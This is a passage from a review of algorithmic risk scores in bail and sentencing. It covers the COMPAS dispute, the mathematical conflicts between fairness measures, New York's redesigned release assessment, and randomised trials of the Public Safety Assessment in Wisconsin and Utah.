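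Some critics think that even making these systems accurate and fair would miss the point. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the interests of whoever makes the decision, and wants researchers to study how automated decisions affect people's welfare. A bail score could be equally accurate for every group even if nobody checked how many defendants lost their jobs while in jail. HRDAG similarly objects that pretrial tools do nothing about homelessness or drug use. If a defendant misses court because she has no way to get there, a ride would help her more than a more accurate score.

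Mayson reverses the charge of distraction, warning that campaigns against algorithms may themselves draw attention away from the real problem, which she takes to be the nature of prediction. Her main remedy is to change how courts respond to risk. If a score identified people likely to miss court, courts could offer them transport or treatment instead of jailing them. Researchers could test whether that help works. It would be much harder to show that arguing about algorithms had stopped a government from providing it, because nobody can observe what that government would have done otherwise.

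## The view that the rules around the machine decide the outcome

A court can respond to a high risk score by jailing the defendant or by arranging a lift to the next hearing. People who hold the third position conclude that a tool has no fixed effect on fairness. They think its effect depends on what the score triggers, where the threshold for a "high" score is set, who has to find and prove a mistake, and what the tool replaces.

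Suppose two counties with similar defendants buy the same bail score. The first used to release nearly everyone. It now jails every defendant who scores above 6 out of 10 and keeps the calculation secret. The second used to jail anyone who could not pay $1,000. It now sends text reminders to people who score above 6, considers detention only for those above 9, and gives the defence lawyer a copy of the calculation. The score is equally accurate in both places, but the first county has become harsher and the second more lenient. *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that the debate over whether risk scores are valid or biased has neglected how judges and others use them.

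### One formula under several policies

The main evidence for this view is the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2019), a simulation of more than 175,000 people arrested in New York City in 2015. Picard, Watkins and colleagues built a risk score purely for research and worked out who would have gone to jail under different policies for using it.

The score estimates the chance of a new arrest within two years. It adds up points for nine factors, including age, sex, past convictions and missed court dates, and sorts people into five risk categories. About 10% of people in the lowest category were arrested again, compared with 72% in the highest. The formula does not use race, and it ranked defendants about equally well within each racial group. But 43% of Black defendants were arrested again, compared with 34% of Hispanic and 26% of white defendants, so Black defendants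 scored higher on average.

The table shows the percentage of each group that would be in jail before trial under each policy, assuming that judges followed it strictly.

| Policy | Black | Hispanic | White | Black–white gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions in 2015 | 31% | 25% | 22% | 9 points |
| Jail the top two risk categories | 37% | 29% | 18% | 19 points |
| Jail the top risk category only | 22% | 16% | 10% | 12 points |
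| Jail everyone charged with a violent felony or domestic violence | 21% | 19% | 15% | 6 points |
| Jail people with such a charge who are also in the top two categories | 13% | 14% | 13% | None |

Three of these policies use the same formula, yet the gap in jailing rates between Black and white defendants ranges from 19 points to none. A policy of jailing only the top category would jail fewer people from every group than the judges did, but it would widen the gap from 9 points to 12. A reformer who wants fewer Black people in jail would prefer that policy to the judges' decisions, but one who wants equal rates would not.

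The scoring rules help explain why the charge matters so much. A 22-year-old man arrested for shoplifting, with three recent convictions for minor offences, gets 22 points, which puts him in the top category. Fourteen of those points are for his age and sex. A 45-year-old man with no record who is charged with violent assault gets 6 points, which puts him in the lowest category. A policy based only on the score jails the younger man and releases the older one. A policy based only on the charge does the reverse, and the combined policy releases both.

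Black defendants in the study were somewhat more likely to have past convictions, jail sentences and missed court dates, which all add points to the score. If detention depends on the score alone, that record can put someone in jail even on a minor charge. Under the combined policy, the record matters only for the 19% of defendants with a serious charge.

However, the figures for the combined policy do not fit well with the others. They imply that over 80% of white defendants with a serious charge were in the top two risk categories, although only 18% of all white defendants were and the formula gives no points for a violent charge. The study also reports a false positive rate of 14% for white defendants under this policy, which is impossible if the other figures are right, because only 10% of white defendants without a new arrest were in the top two categories. The combined policy cannot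 jail more people than the charge-only policy, so it would jail at most 19% of defendants, compared with about 27% under the judges. But it is less certain that the racial gap would disappear.

A small gap in percentage points can also be a large relative difference. Picard and colleagues tried a stricter version that jailed only people who faced a violent charge and were in the top risk category, about 3% of defendants. Few people would be detained by mistake, but the false positive rate was six times as high for Black defendants (2.4%) as for white defendants (0.4%).

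The simulation does not report how many new arrests each policy would have prevented or allowed, so it cannot show what harm the lower detention rates would cause. New York law also did not let judges set bail on the basis of danger to the public, and a score that predicts arrests measures that danger.

### New York's redesigned release assessment

New York City had a chance to apply similar ideas to a tool that judges see. The Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit organisation that interviews people before their first court appearance, has made release recommendations since the 1970s. In November 2019 it replaced the 2003 version of its assessment. *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Fox and Peterson, 2020) lists three goals for the new version: maintaining high court attendance, reducing pretrial detention, and reducing racial and other disparities.

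Two research teams tested about 2,000 possible factors and kept eight. Jens Ludwig, who had worked on the New York bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, led one team. Each person starts with 25 points and loses some for things like past warrants and convictions. The 2003 version also gave credit for a full-time job, but the new one does not.

The teams then chose a threshold that would recommend unconditional release, with no bail or supervision, for as many people as possible without increasing the projected number of missed court dates. On past cases, the new version recommended release for 88.4% of people, compared with 34.8% under the old one. The largest difference between racial groups fell from 9.4 percentage points to 4.3. The lenient threshold probably accounts for much of this, since there is less room for a gap when a tool recommends release for almost everyone.

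The choice of what to predict probably helped too. Under New York law, judges must consider whether a defendant will return to court, so the assessment predicts attendance instead of arrest. Attendance there does not vary by race the way arrests do. During the first four months, the assessment recommended release for 83.9% of Black, 83.5% of white and 85.8% of Hispanic defendants.

The designers also made errors easier to challenge. Judges and lawyers receive a report that lists each factor, the evidence for it and the points it added to the score. If the report includes someone else's warrant, the lawyer can point this out and the court can correct the score during the hearing.

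### What changed after the redesign

The new assessment arrived only weeks before a reform that, from 1 January 2020, ended bail and pretrial detention for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies. In *One Year Later*, Rempel and Weill (2021) found that New York City judges set bail in 35% of nonviolent felony cases in 2019 and 14% in 2020. The law caused most of that fall, because in most of these cases judges could no longer set bail, whatever the assessment recommended.

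Violent felonies offer a better test of the tool, because nearly all of them remained eligible for bail. Judges set bail in 65% of these cases in early 2019 and 41% in early 2020. But the rate of unconditional release, which the assessment recommended for 74% of these defendants, hardly changed, from 34% in 2019 to 33% in early 2020. Judges had instead turned to supervised release, in which staff keep in contact with the defendant. In December 2019 the city had opened that programme to people facing any charge, and this explains the fall in bail better than the new assessment does.

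Courts stopped using the assessment from March to September 2020 because of the pandemic. Just before the suspension, judges in violent felony cases jailed or set bail for Black and white defendants at rates that differed by 7 percentage points. The gap was 6 points in the first months without the assessment, 17 points that summer and 21 points after the assessment returned. These figures provide no evidence that the assessment narrowed the gap, but its effect can't be isolated from those of the pandemic and changes to the bail law.

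Later data show more clearly how often judges departed from the recommendations. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, examined 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. In violent felony cases, the assessment recommended release for 78% of Black defendants and 77% of white defendants. When it did, judges granted unconditional release to 26% of the Black defendants and 43% of the white defendants. This 17-point gap shrank to 9 points after the researchers accounted for differences in charges, criminal history and other factors. They could not tell whether the judges had considered the assessment.

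The bail law had mixed results. Rempel, Lu and Monaghan (2026), in *Bail Reform at Five Years*, estimate that courts across the state detained defendants in almost 90,000 fewer cases from 2020 to 2024 than they would have under 2019 practices. The parts of the law that relied on judges' discretion achieved much less. Judges now had to consider what a defendant could afford, yet the median cash bail for a violent felony rose from $10,000 to $15,000, and the share of people who paid bail within five days of their first hearing fell from 36% to 19%. This supports a narrower version of the third position, that rules change outcomes when they remove an option but not necessarily when they require a judge to consider something.

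Racial disparity in the city's jails also grew in relative terms. Black people were 5.3 times as likely as white people to be in jail in March 2019, according to a Vera Institute of Justice analysis reported in City & State New York's *Bail reform reduced jail populations, but racial disparities worsened* (2021). By June 2022, Vera put the figure at more than seven times.

### Objections from both sides

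Supporters of automation object that this view holds machines to a standard that human judging never meets. New York's bail statute, which LegalFix reproduces in *Pretrial Services Agencies* (2019), requires release tools to give results free from discrimination and to undergo regular validation studies, and it lets the public request the data, whereas no judge has to publish a validation study. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes bail hearings that last two to five minutes, in which judges reproduce racial and economic inequalities. Goh and colleagues found that when the assessment recommended release in a nonviolent felony case, judges granted it unconditionally 72% of the time in the Bronx but only about 40% of the time in Manhattan. If courts wait for ideal rules before they adopt a score, defendants will face these problems in the meantime.

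That is a good reason not to reject a tool merely because the rules around it are imperfect, but it does not show that the benefit comes from the tool rather than the rules. In the simulation by Picard and colleagues, limiting detention to serious charges reduced the detention rate from about 27% to 19% without using a risk score. New York's legislature also cut detention by changing the law.

Opponents of automation doubt that good rules will be adopted, or that they will last. Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. A study by Megan Stevenson, abstracted in the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversaw how Kentucky's judges used the scores. New York amended its bail law six months after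 it took effect. In 2024, 18% of pretrial detention cases were eligible for bail because of those amendments. A later government can also keep a score that a court adopted under a lenient policy and make the policy harsher, much as US immigration authorities did when they stopped their tool from recommending release.

However, most of New York's reform has survived, and further amendments in 2022 and 2023 did not increase detention. One state's experience cannot show how often good rules last, but a court choosing a tool today has to consider the rules it is likely to have in five years as well as the ones the tool's designers recommend.

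### Where the three positions part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether a state should jail anyone because of a prediction. The rest depends largely on six factual questions.

- Can designers remove bias from the data? Supporters of automation think so, while critics doubt it for any tool trained on arrests. New York's experience suggests that a different choice of outcome can avoid part of the problem.
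- Do judges use advice well? A score helps only if they do, and the third position also needs evidence that training or stricter rules can change how judges respond.
- Are language models even-handed? The case for consistency assumes that a model will treat two people with the same legal claim alike, even if their names or ways of writing differ.
- Does speed cost quality? The answer depends on whether the time saved comes from checks that would have caught mistakes.
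- Can people contest errors? A printed list of factors helps only if someone has the time and knowledge to check it, and if the person who hears the challenge is willing to overrule the machine.
- Do poorer people gain? Cheap legal help could reach people who now have none, or replace the human help that some of them already receive.

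## Does biased data make biased legal decisions?

Biased records often produce biased predictions, but the size and even the direction of the bias depend on how the records became biased. People may also agree on how many errors a tool makes and still disagree about whether its predictions are biased, because the usual measures of fairness conflict when the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another.

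### How bias gets into the data

Designers have to choose a recorded event, called the label, for a tool to predict. In criminal justice the label is usually an arrest, which depends on where police search as well as on who commits crimes. Arrests also miss many offenders. According to FBI figures cited in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. *Algorithms and Recidivism* (Scaria, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 126 papers and found 24 legal papers that raise concerns about biased training data, a count that indicates how common the concern is but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

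Records can also leave people out. Only released defendants can miss court, so bail data don't show whether jailed defendants would have. Suppose judges are stricter with Black defendants and release only those who make an unusually good impression in the courtroom. The Black defendants they release will then miss court less often than released white defendants with the same record. A model trained on both groups may therefore underestimate the risk of Black defendants in general, giving lower risk scores to the group the judges' prejudice harmed.

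Published court decisions are selective in a different way. A model trained on refugee appeals would learn mostly from the cases of people who had already lost once, because those who win rarely need to appeal.

A proxy is a recorded fact that gives information about something the designers left out. In a segregated city, a postcode can reveal a person's race. Age is a less obvious proxy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that risk scores typically include age, and that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white defendants. Dropping age would make the scores less accurate because young people reoffend more. But Scaria and colleagues point out that youth counts only as a risk in these scores, whereas a judge may also see it as a reason for leniency.

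Finally, the data may contain too few records of some groups. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), an audit by the news organisation ProPublica, covers thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, but very few Native Americans. It estimates their odds of a medium or high score at about four times those of otherwise similar white defendants. The margin of error runs from slightly lower odds to about 18 times higher, so the audit cannot establish whether the score treated them fairly.

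A formula that fits men well may also overestimate the risk for women, who made up about a fifth of the sample. Among people COMPAS rated as high risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. The company offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people through a public records request and compared the scores of those awaiting trial with their later criminal records. It treated a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table shows its results for the two largest groups. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who had scored below 5.

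| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged but did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged but reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged and did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely not to have been flagged.

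Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that flagged Black and white defendants reoffended at similar rates (63% and 59%). Researchers led by Anthony Flores found that the score was calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. ProPublica answered that the score looks very different to defendants "wrongly classified as future criminals".

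Critics also questioned ProPublica's data and its choice of cut-off. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a processing error had put too many reoffenders in the data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error lowers the share of flagged people who reoffended but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates. The racial gap also remains with a higher cut-off. When ProPublica flagged only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not reoffend.

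Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and charge lowered the ratio to 1.72, so differences in those factors explain part of the gap.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' findings are mathematically related. The base rate (p) is the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the false negative rate.

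In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. Because a share PPV of all flags are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying these gives the number of people the tool wrongly flags. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

**False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

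If a tool has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate (FNR) in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates must differ. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 1,200 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. It would wrongly flag 260 of the 600 actual negatives in the first group (43%) and 156 of the 840 in the second (19%).

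| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 600 | 360 |
| People the tool correctly flags | 390 | 234 |
| People the tool wrongly flags | 260 | 156 |
| People who do not reoffend | 600 | 840 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

The group with the higher reoffending rate gets more flags, and so more wrong ones. It also has fewer people who do not reoffend, so each of them is more likely to be wrongly flagged.

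By ProPublica's count, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in Broward County reoffended. If Black defendants had reoffended at the same rate as white defendants, and their positive predictive value and false negative rate had stayed the same, their false positive rate would have been about 27% instead of 45%. The difference in reoffending rates therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the gap between the two groups' false positive rates.

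Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability and have no cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

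A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends (its base rate), y the average score of those who reoffend, and x the average score of those who do not. In a calibrated score, the group's average must equal its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups but p is different, the equation can hold for both only when y is 1 and x is 0, meaning that everyone who reoffends has a score of 100% and everyone else has a score of zero.

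Predictions can come close to meeting all three conditions only if they are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem also applies to probabilities that people estimate, so a court cannot avoid the conflict by going back to unaided judges.

### Which measure does justice require?

Northpointe's measure matters most to a judge interpreting a score. If a score of 7 meant a 60% chance of reoffending for white defendants but 45% for Black defendants, a judge who wanted to treat equal risks equally would have to take race into account. Kleinberg and colleagues give this as the reason to want calibration.

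ProPublica's measure matters most to a defendant who would not reoffend. Such a defendant does not deserve a higher chance of being wrongly flagged just because other members of the same group reoffend more often. Chouldechova calculates that if every flag added 12 months to a sentence, Black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend would serve an average of about 2.6 months more than white defendants who did not reoffend. If the flag led to help instead, such as a lift to court, the higher false positive rate would give Black defendants more of that help.

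Neither measure is enough by itself. On ProPublica's figures, a score that gave every Black defendant 51% and every white defendant 39% would be perfectly calibrated, even though it depended only on race. A designer could also equalise false positive rates by flagging more white defendants at random, which would not help anyone. Calibration is a reasonable minimum for a score that judges will read, but error rates better show who is harmed by its mistakes.

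Both measures also inherit any fault in the label. A score can be calibrated for arrests but not for crimes.

### A model without race in New York

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, tested whether a model can discriminate by race without using race as an input. They built a model like the bail model of Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, using 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Its inputs covered the current charge and criminal history but left out race, ethnicity and gender. They set its threshold so it recommended release for 73% of defendants, the same share that judges released.

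They then compared white and Black defendants with the same "misconduct potential", meaning whether they would miss court or be arrested again if released. The model recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential. The total gap in its recommendations was 10.4 points, so differences in misconduct potential explained only about a quarter of it.

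Like the earlier bail study, this one used the near-random assignment of cases to 268 judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose a judge releases 70% of Black defendants, and 32% of those released miss court or are arrested again. The figure is 36% for a judge who releases 80% and 40% for one who releases 90%. If the trend continues, it would be about 44% for a judge who released everyone, which estimates the misconduct rate for all Black defendants, including those whom real judges jailed.

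With the actual data, this method gave a misconduct rate of 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants. Using the same kind of extrapolation, the researchers estimated that 22.6% of white defendants and 21.3% of Black defendants would be recommended for release by the model and then commit misconduct.

These figures imply that the model would recommend release for about 65% of white defendants who would commit misconduct (22.6 divided by 34.6), but only 49% of Black defendants who would. Among people who would not commit misconduct, the gap was much smaller, and it was statistically significant only when the model released relatively few people. Most of the 8-point difference therefore came from leniency towards white defendants who would have missed court or faced a new arrest. The model still treated the two groups unequally, but not mainly by jailing more Black defendants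 who would not have committed misconduct.

The same argument made against ProPublica's result also applies here. The estimated base rates differ, so we would expect a gap of this kind from an imperfect model that was close to calibrated. Among defendants who received the same recommendation, Black defendants had a somewhat higher misconduct rate than white defendants. Someone who shared Northpointe's view could cite this as evidence that the model was not biased against Black defendants. The gap is strong evidence that leaving out race does not produce equal treatment of people who would behave the same way, but it does not settle whether the law should require equal treatment in that sense.

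Using only the study's released defendants, as a simpler audit would, lowered the estimate by just 1.2 points, so selective records did little to distort the measurement here. A simple formula modelled on a widely used bail score had a gap of 6.7 points, which suggests that the problem was not limited to complex machine learning.

The judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, a gap of 7.2 points. At the same overall release rate, the model's gap was larger. A court could therefore widen the gap if it adopted the model and kept jailing as many people as before. This is consistent with the earlier finding that an algorithm could help Black defendants, because it would do so by jailing far fewer people.

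### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to predict a different outcome, such as court attendance, as New York's redesigned release assessment does. This is also the easiest remedy to defend legally, because the formula does not need race as an input. But predicting attendance gives judges no information about whether a defendant is dangerous, which many American bail laws require them to consider.

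Designers can also adjust the inputs. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) showed in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* that when a score adds up points, the unfair gap is the sum of the gaps its inputs create. Suppose Black defendants have on average half a conviction more than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, because police watched them more closely. If each conviction adds 4 points to the score, convictions add 2 points to the gap.

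The researchers estimated each of these differences, subtracted it from the inputs and rebuilt the score. A conventional score had rated Black defendants 2.5 percentage points riskier than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and the adjustment removed that difference. The new score was also more accurate, with a 12.1% lower mean squared error. However, this gain came from correcting for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, so making a score fairer won't necessarily make it more accurate by itself.

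A third option is to constrain the training so that the computer looks for the most accurate formula among those with no such gap. On the same data, this formula cannot be more accurate than the best unconstrained one, and is usually less accurate. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues argue in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* that a designer who shares society's aims should not change the training for the sake of equity. Even biased data can contain useful information, so in their view the designer should make the best prediction possible. Concern for equity can then affect whom the court releases based on that prediction.

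Courts can bring the groups' false positive rates together most directly by setting a different threshold for each group. A court might flag white defendants who score 5 or more and Black defendants who score 7 or more. It would then flag a white defendant with a score of 6 but not a Black defendant with the same score. Flags would also stop meaning the same thing for both groups, and the court would miss more Black defendants who go on to reoffend.

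Chouldechova estimated what would happen in Broward County if false positive rates were equal across racial groups and flagged defendants in each group were equally likely to reoffend. The tool would have to miss about 70% of Black defendants who reoffended, compared with 28% in ProPublica's data. Letting flagged defendants' likelihood of reoffending differ slightly between groups makes this trade-off much less severe, and Chouldechova prefers that approach in at least some cases.

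American law makes several of these remedies risky. Under the Constitution's equal protection clause, courts closely examine any government decision that uses race, and the state must show that the use of race is narrowly tailored to its purpose. Separate thresholds use race openly, and so does the adjustment to inputs, because the formula requires each defendant's race. Arnold and colleagues say the legal status of their method is unclear.

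According to Scaria and colleagues, a defendant who challenges a tool that does not use race must prove discriminatory intent as well as unequal effects. The law can therefore make it easier to challenge a correction for racial bias than the bias itself.

European law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification, even if no one intended it. But *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that victims must first show that the rule affects their group disproportionately. This is difficult for a person who sees only their own result. The law also has no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable disparities, so a designer cannot look up which measure of fairness to satisfy.

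### When the records contain no right answer

Most legal decisions, unlike bail predictions, cannot be checked against later events. In refugee law, for example, a tribunal has to decide whether a person has a well-founded fear of persecution, and for most rejected claimants, nobody finds out whether they would have been safe.

*When Fairness Isn't Statistical* (Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, 2025) tested whether standard statistical methods could detect unfairness in 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions from 1996 to 2022. About 92% came from the appeal division, and the collection includes only decisions the authorities made public. Tribunals granted protection in 27.1% of the cases.

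The researchers first compared grant rates directly and found large differences between judges, years and groups of claimants. Individual judges' grant rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The grant rate was 2.5% in 2000 and 40.1% in 2012. Women succeeded in 20% of cases and LGBTQIA+ claimants in 12.2%, compared with an average of 26.3% in this part of the analysis.

Next, they had a program sort the decisions into two clusters by how similar their wording was. One cluster contained 89.3% of all successful claims, but the clusters did not differ significantly by the claimant's gender or LGBTQIA+ status. Finally, they trained models to predict the result. The hearing date was the most useful input, while gender, age and LGBTQIA+ status together accounted for only 5.6% of the main model's predictive weight.

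An auditor who used only the first method might report discrimination against women and LGBTQIA+ people, while one who used either of the others might find little sign of it. The prediction results are also weaker than they first appear. Barale and colleagues report "accuracy" of up to 93.8%, but that figure is an F1 score, which is a different measure, and it covers 592 decisions by six judges they selected for their high or low grant rates. On the full collection, the model that used recorded facts about each case was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 72.9% for always guessing "rejected".

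Even a large, reliable gap would not prove bias. Refugee law protects people who face persecution for their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, so a tribunal has to consider characteristics that a bail judge must ignore. If one judge mostly hears claims from a country that has just held peaceful elections and another mostly hears claims from a country at war, their grant rates should differ.

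In the sample of six judges, claims by LGBTQIA+ people and minors went disproportionately to the strict ones. When the lenient judges heard LGBTQIA+ claims, the success rate was 54 points higher. That could mean the strict judges were biased, or that the two groups of judges received different kinds of cases. The data cannot distinguish these explanations because the cases do not appear to have been assigned randomly.

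Other researchers accept less direct evidence. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) treats a decision as free of certain biases if it would stay the same in similar cases under a different judge or political climate. It then uses variation in results as a proxy for bias. This works best where courts assign cases at random, as in the Miami asylum court. Without random assignment, researchers can easily mistake differences between cases for differences between judges.

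Barale and colleagues' results show why it would be a mistake to train a model on Canadian refugee decisions and assume it had learned refugee law, because it might have learned which years and judges were lenient. The results do not show that the decisions are fair, and grant rates of 0% and 100% are a good reason to investigate further.

### What would settle the dispute

For risk scores, the most useful study would compare judges and a tool on the same randomly assigned cases, using the same measures of fairness for both. Arnold and colleagues have come close to this in New York, but their definition of misconduct still includes new arrests. Repeating the analysis with missed court dates alone would show how much of the gap depends on policing. Confidential surveys about crimes people have committed could also help check arrest data, although some people would lie. Developers would also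 have to publish calibration and error rates for each group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report calibration measures.

Refugee cases need a different kind of test. Several experienced adjudicators could independently decide the same files without knowing how the tribunal had ruled. Researchers could change details that should not affect the result, such as the claimant's gender in a claim based only on political opinion, and see whether the decisions changed. They could also give the same files to a model. If the adjudicators often disagreed, there would be no single right answer for a model to learn from past decisions, and its designers would have to say whose judgment it should follow.

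None of these studies could show whether ProPublica's measure or Northpointe's is better. That depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would not have reoffended, compared with releasing someone who would. A legislature could make the choice openly, after seeing how many people would be jailed and how many would reoffend under each measure.

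## What happened when courts adopted risk scores

Correcting the data behind a risk score helps defendants only if judges act on the score. In two randomised trials, judges made the recommended decision about six percentage points more often when they could see the score, and rearrest rates barely differed. Less rigorous studies of whole states found larger effects on some bail decisions and sentences. In Kentucky and Virginia, white defendants benefited more from lenient recommendations than Black defendants with similar scores.

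### The Dane County trial

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial that Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Soon after an arrest there, a court commissioner decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The trial tested how the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) affected these decisions.

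*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. The commissioner received a printout for even-numbered cases only, showing the person's risk scores, a recommendation and the criminal history behind them. Prosecutors could not influence the numbering, so the two groups should have been alike.

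PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing where the risk score seems to have affected the decision. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail for a defendant who had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the score, which favoured a signature bond.

In one trial, commissioners saw risk scores for some people but not for others. The first analyses covered 1,891 people, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Commissioners gave signature bonds to 705 of the 943 people whose scores they did not see, and to 705 of the 948 whose scores they did. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), published in PNAS in 2025, compared each decision with the score's recommendation.

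| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner made the recommended decision | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Commissioner released, score recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Commissioner set cash bail, score recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

According to the trial's own figures, commissioners made the recommended decision 70% of the time without seeing the score, and showing it to them raised that rate by only 5.6 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi instead give the 70% as how often judges followed the score.

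Randomisation let the researchers measure whether the score reduced mistakes, even though they could not observe what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Suppose that T out of every 100 people would commit a new crime if released on a signature bond. T is unknown, but it should be the same in both groups because people were assigned at random. Without the score, commissioners set cash bail for 25 people, and 20 of the 75 released on signature bonds commit a new crime. The other T − 20 people who would have committed one must be among the 25, so 45 − T people receive cash bail needlessly. With the score, commissioners again set cash bail for 25 people, but only 18 of the 75 released on signature bonds commit a new crime, so 43 − T people receive cash bail needlessly. The score therefore prevents two needless bail decisions per 100 people, whatever T is.

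In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in either kind of mistake, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a violent crime. They also found none when they looked separately at white and non-white people and at men and women. The first analysis had found tentative signs that the score made commissioners more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men, but little effect on racial differences.

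The score had a higher false positive rate because it was harsher than the commissioners. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while they set it in about 25%. No group in the trial had its cases decided by the score alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range for its error rate, but even the lowest error rate in that range was worse than the commissioners'. The difference was especially clear for non-white people. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, and it too was harsher than the commissioners.

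With about 950 people in each group, this analysis would usually have detected a fall in rearrests from 27% to 21%, but it could easily have missed a fall of two or three points. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the full trial, which had more cases. The score changed some decisions. Among people it rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received signature bonds when commissioners saw the score and 58% when they did not. Most of that difference came from people who instead had to pay $500 or less. But 28% of all people in the group with scores went on to commit a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without, and the difference was not statistically significant. There were also no significant differences in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

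According to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, the county planned to print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the summary of these results came out.

### A second trial with harsher judges

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports data on 9,855 cases from another randomised trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first bail decision without a hearing or any input from the defendant or a lawyer. They read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal record they chose to look up.

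In Utah, judges were harsher than the score. It recommended release without cash bail for about 65% of people, but judges granted this to only 18% when they could not see the score and 24% when they could. Agreement between judge and score rose from about 42% to 48%, almost the same increase as in Dane County. The paper's tables imply that about 16% of people whose judges could not see the score were arrested again within two years, compared with about 17% of those whose judges could, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

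Both trials used the same formula, but each area has its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation. Imai and colleagues conclude that whether Utah's judges made better decisions with the score depends on how much harm one thinks cash bail does. If cash bail does a lot of harm, releasing more people with no clear rise in crime is an improvement.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. The guidelines recommended alternatives to prison or jail, such as probation, for nonviolent offenders with low scores, and allowed longer sentences for sex offenders with high scores. Judges kept the final decision in both cases.

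*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared nonviolent offenders just below the cut-off for a lenient recommendation with those just above it. The two groups were nearly identical, so the recommendation most likely explains any difference in their sentences. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, although they followed it less than half the time.

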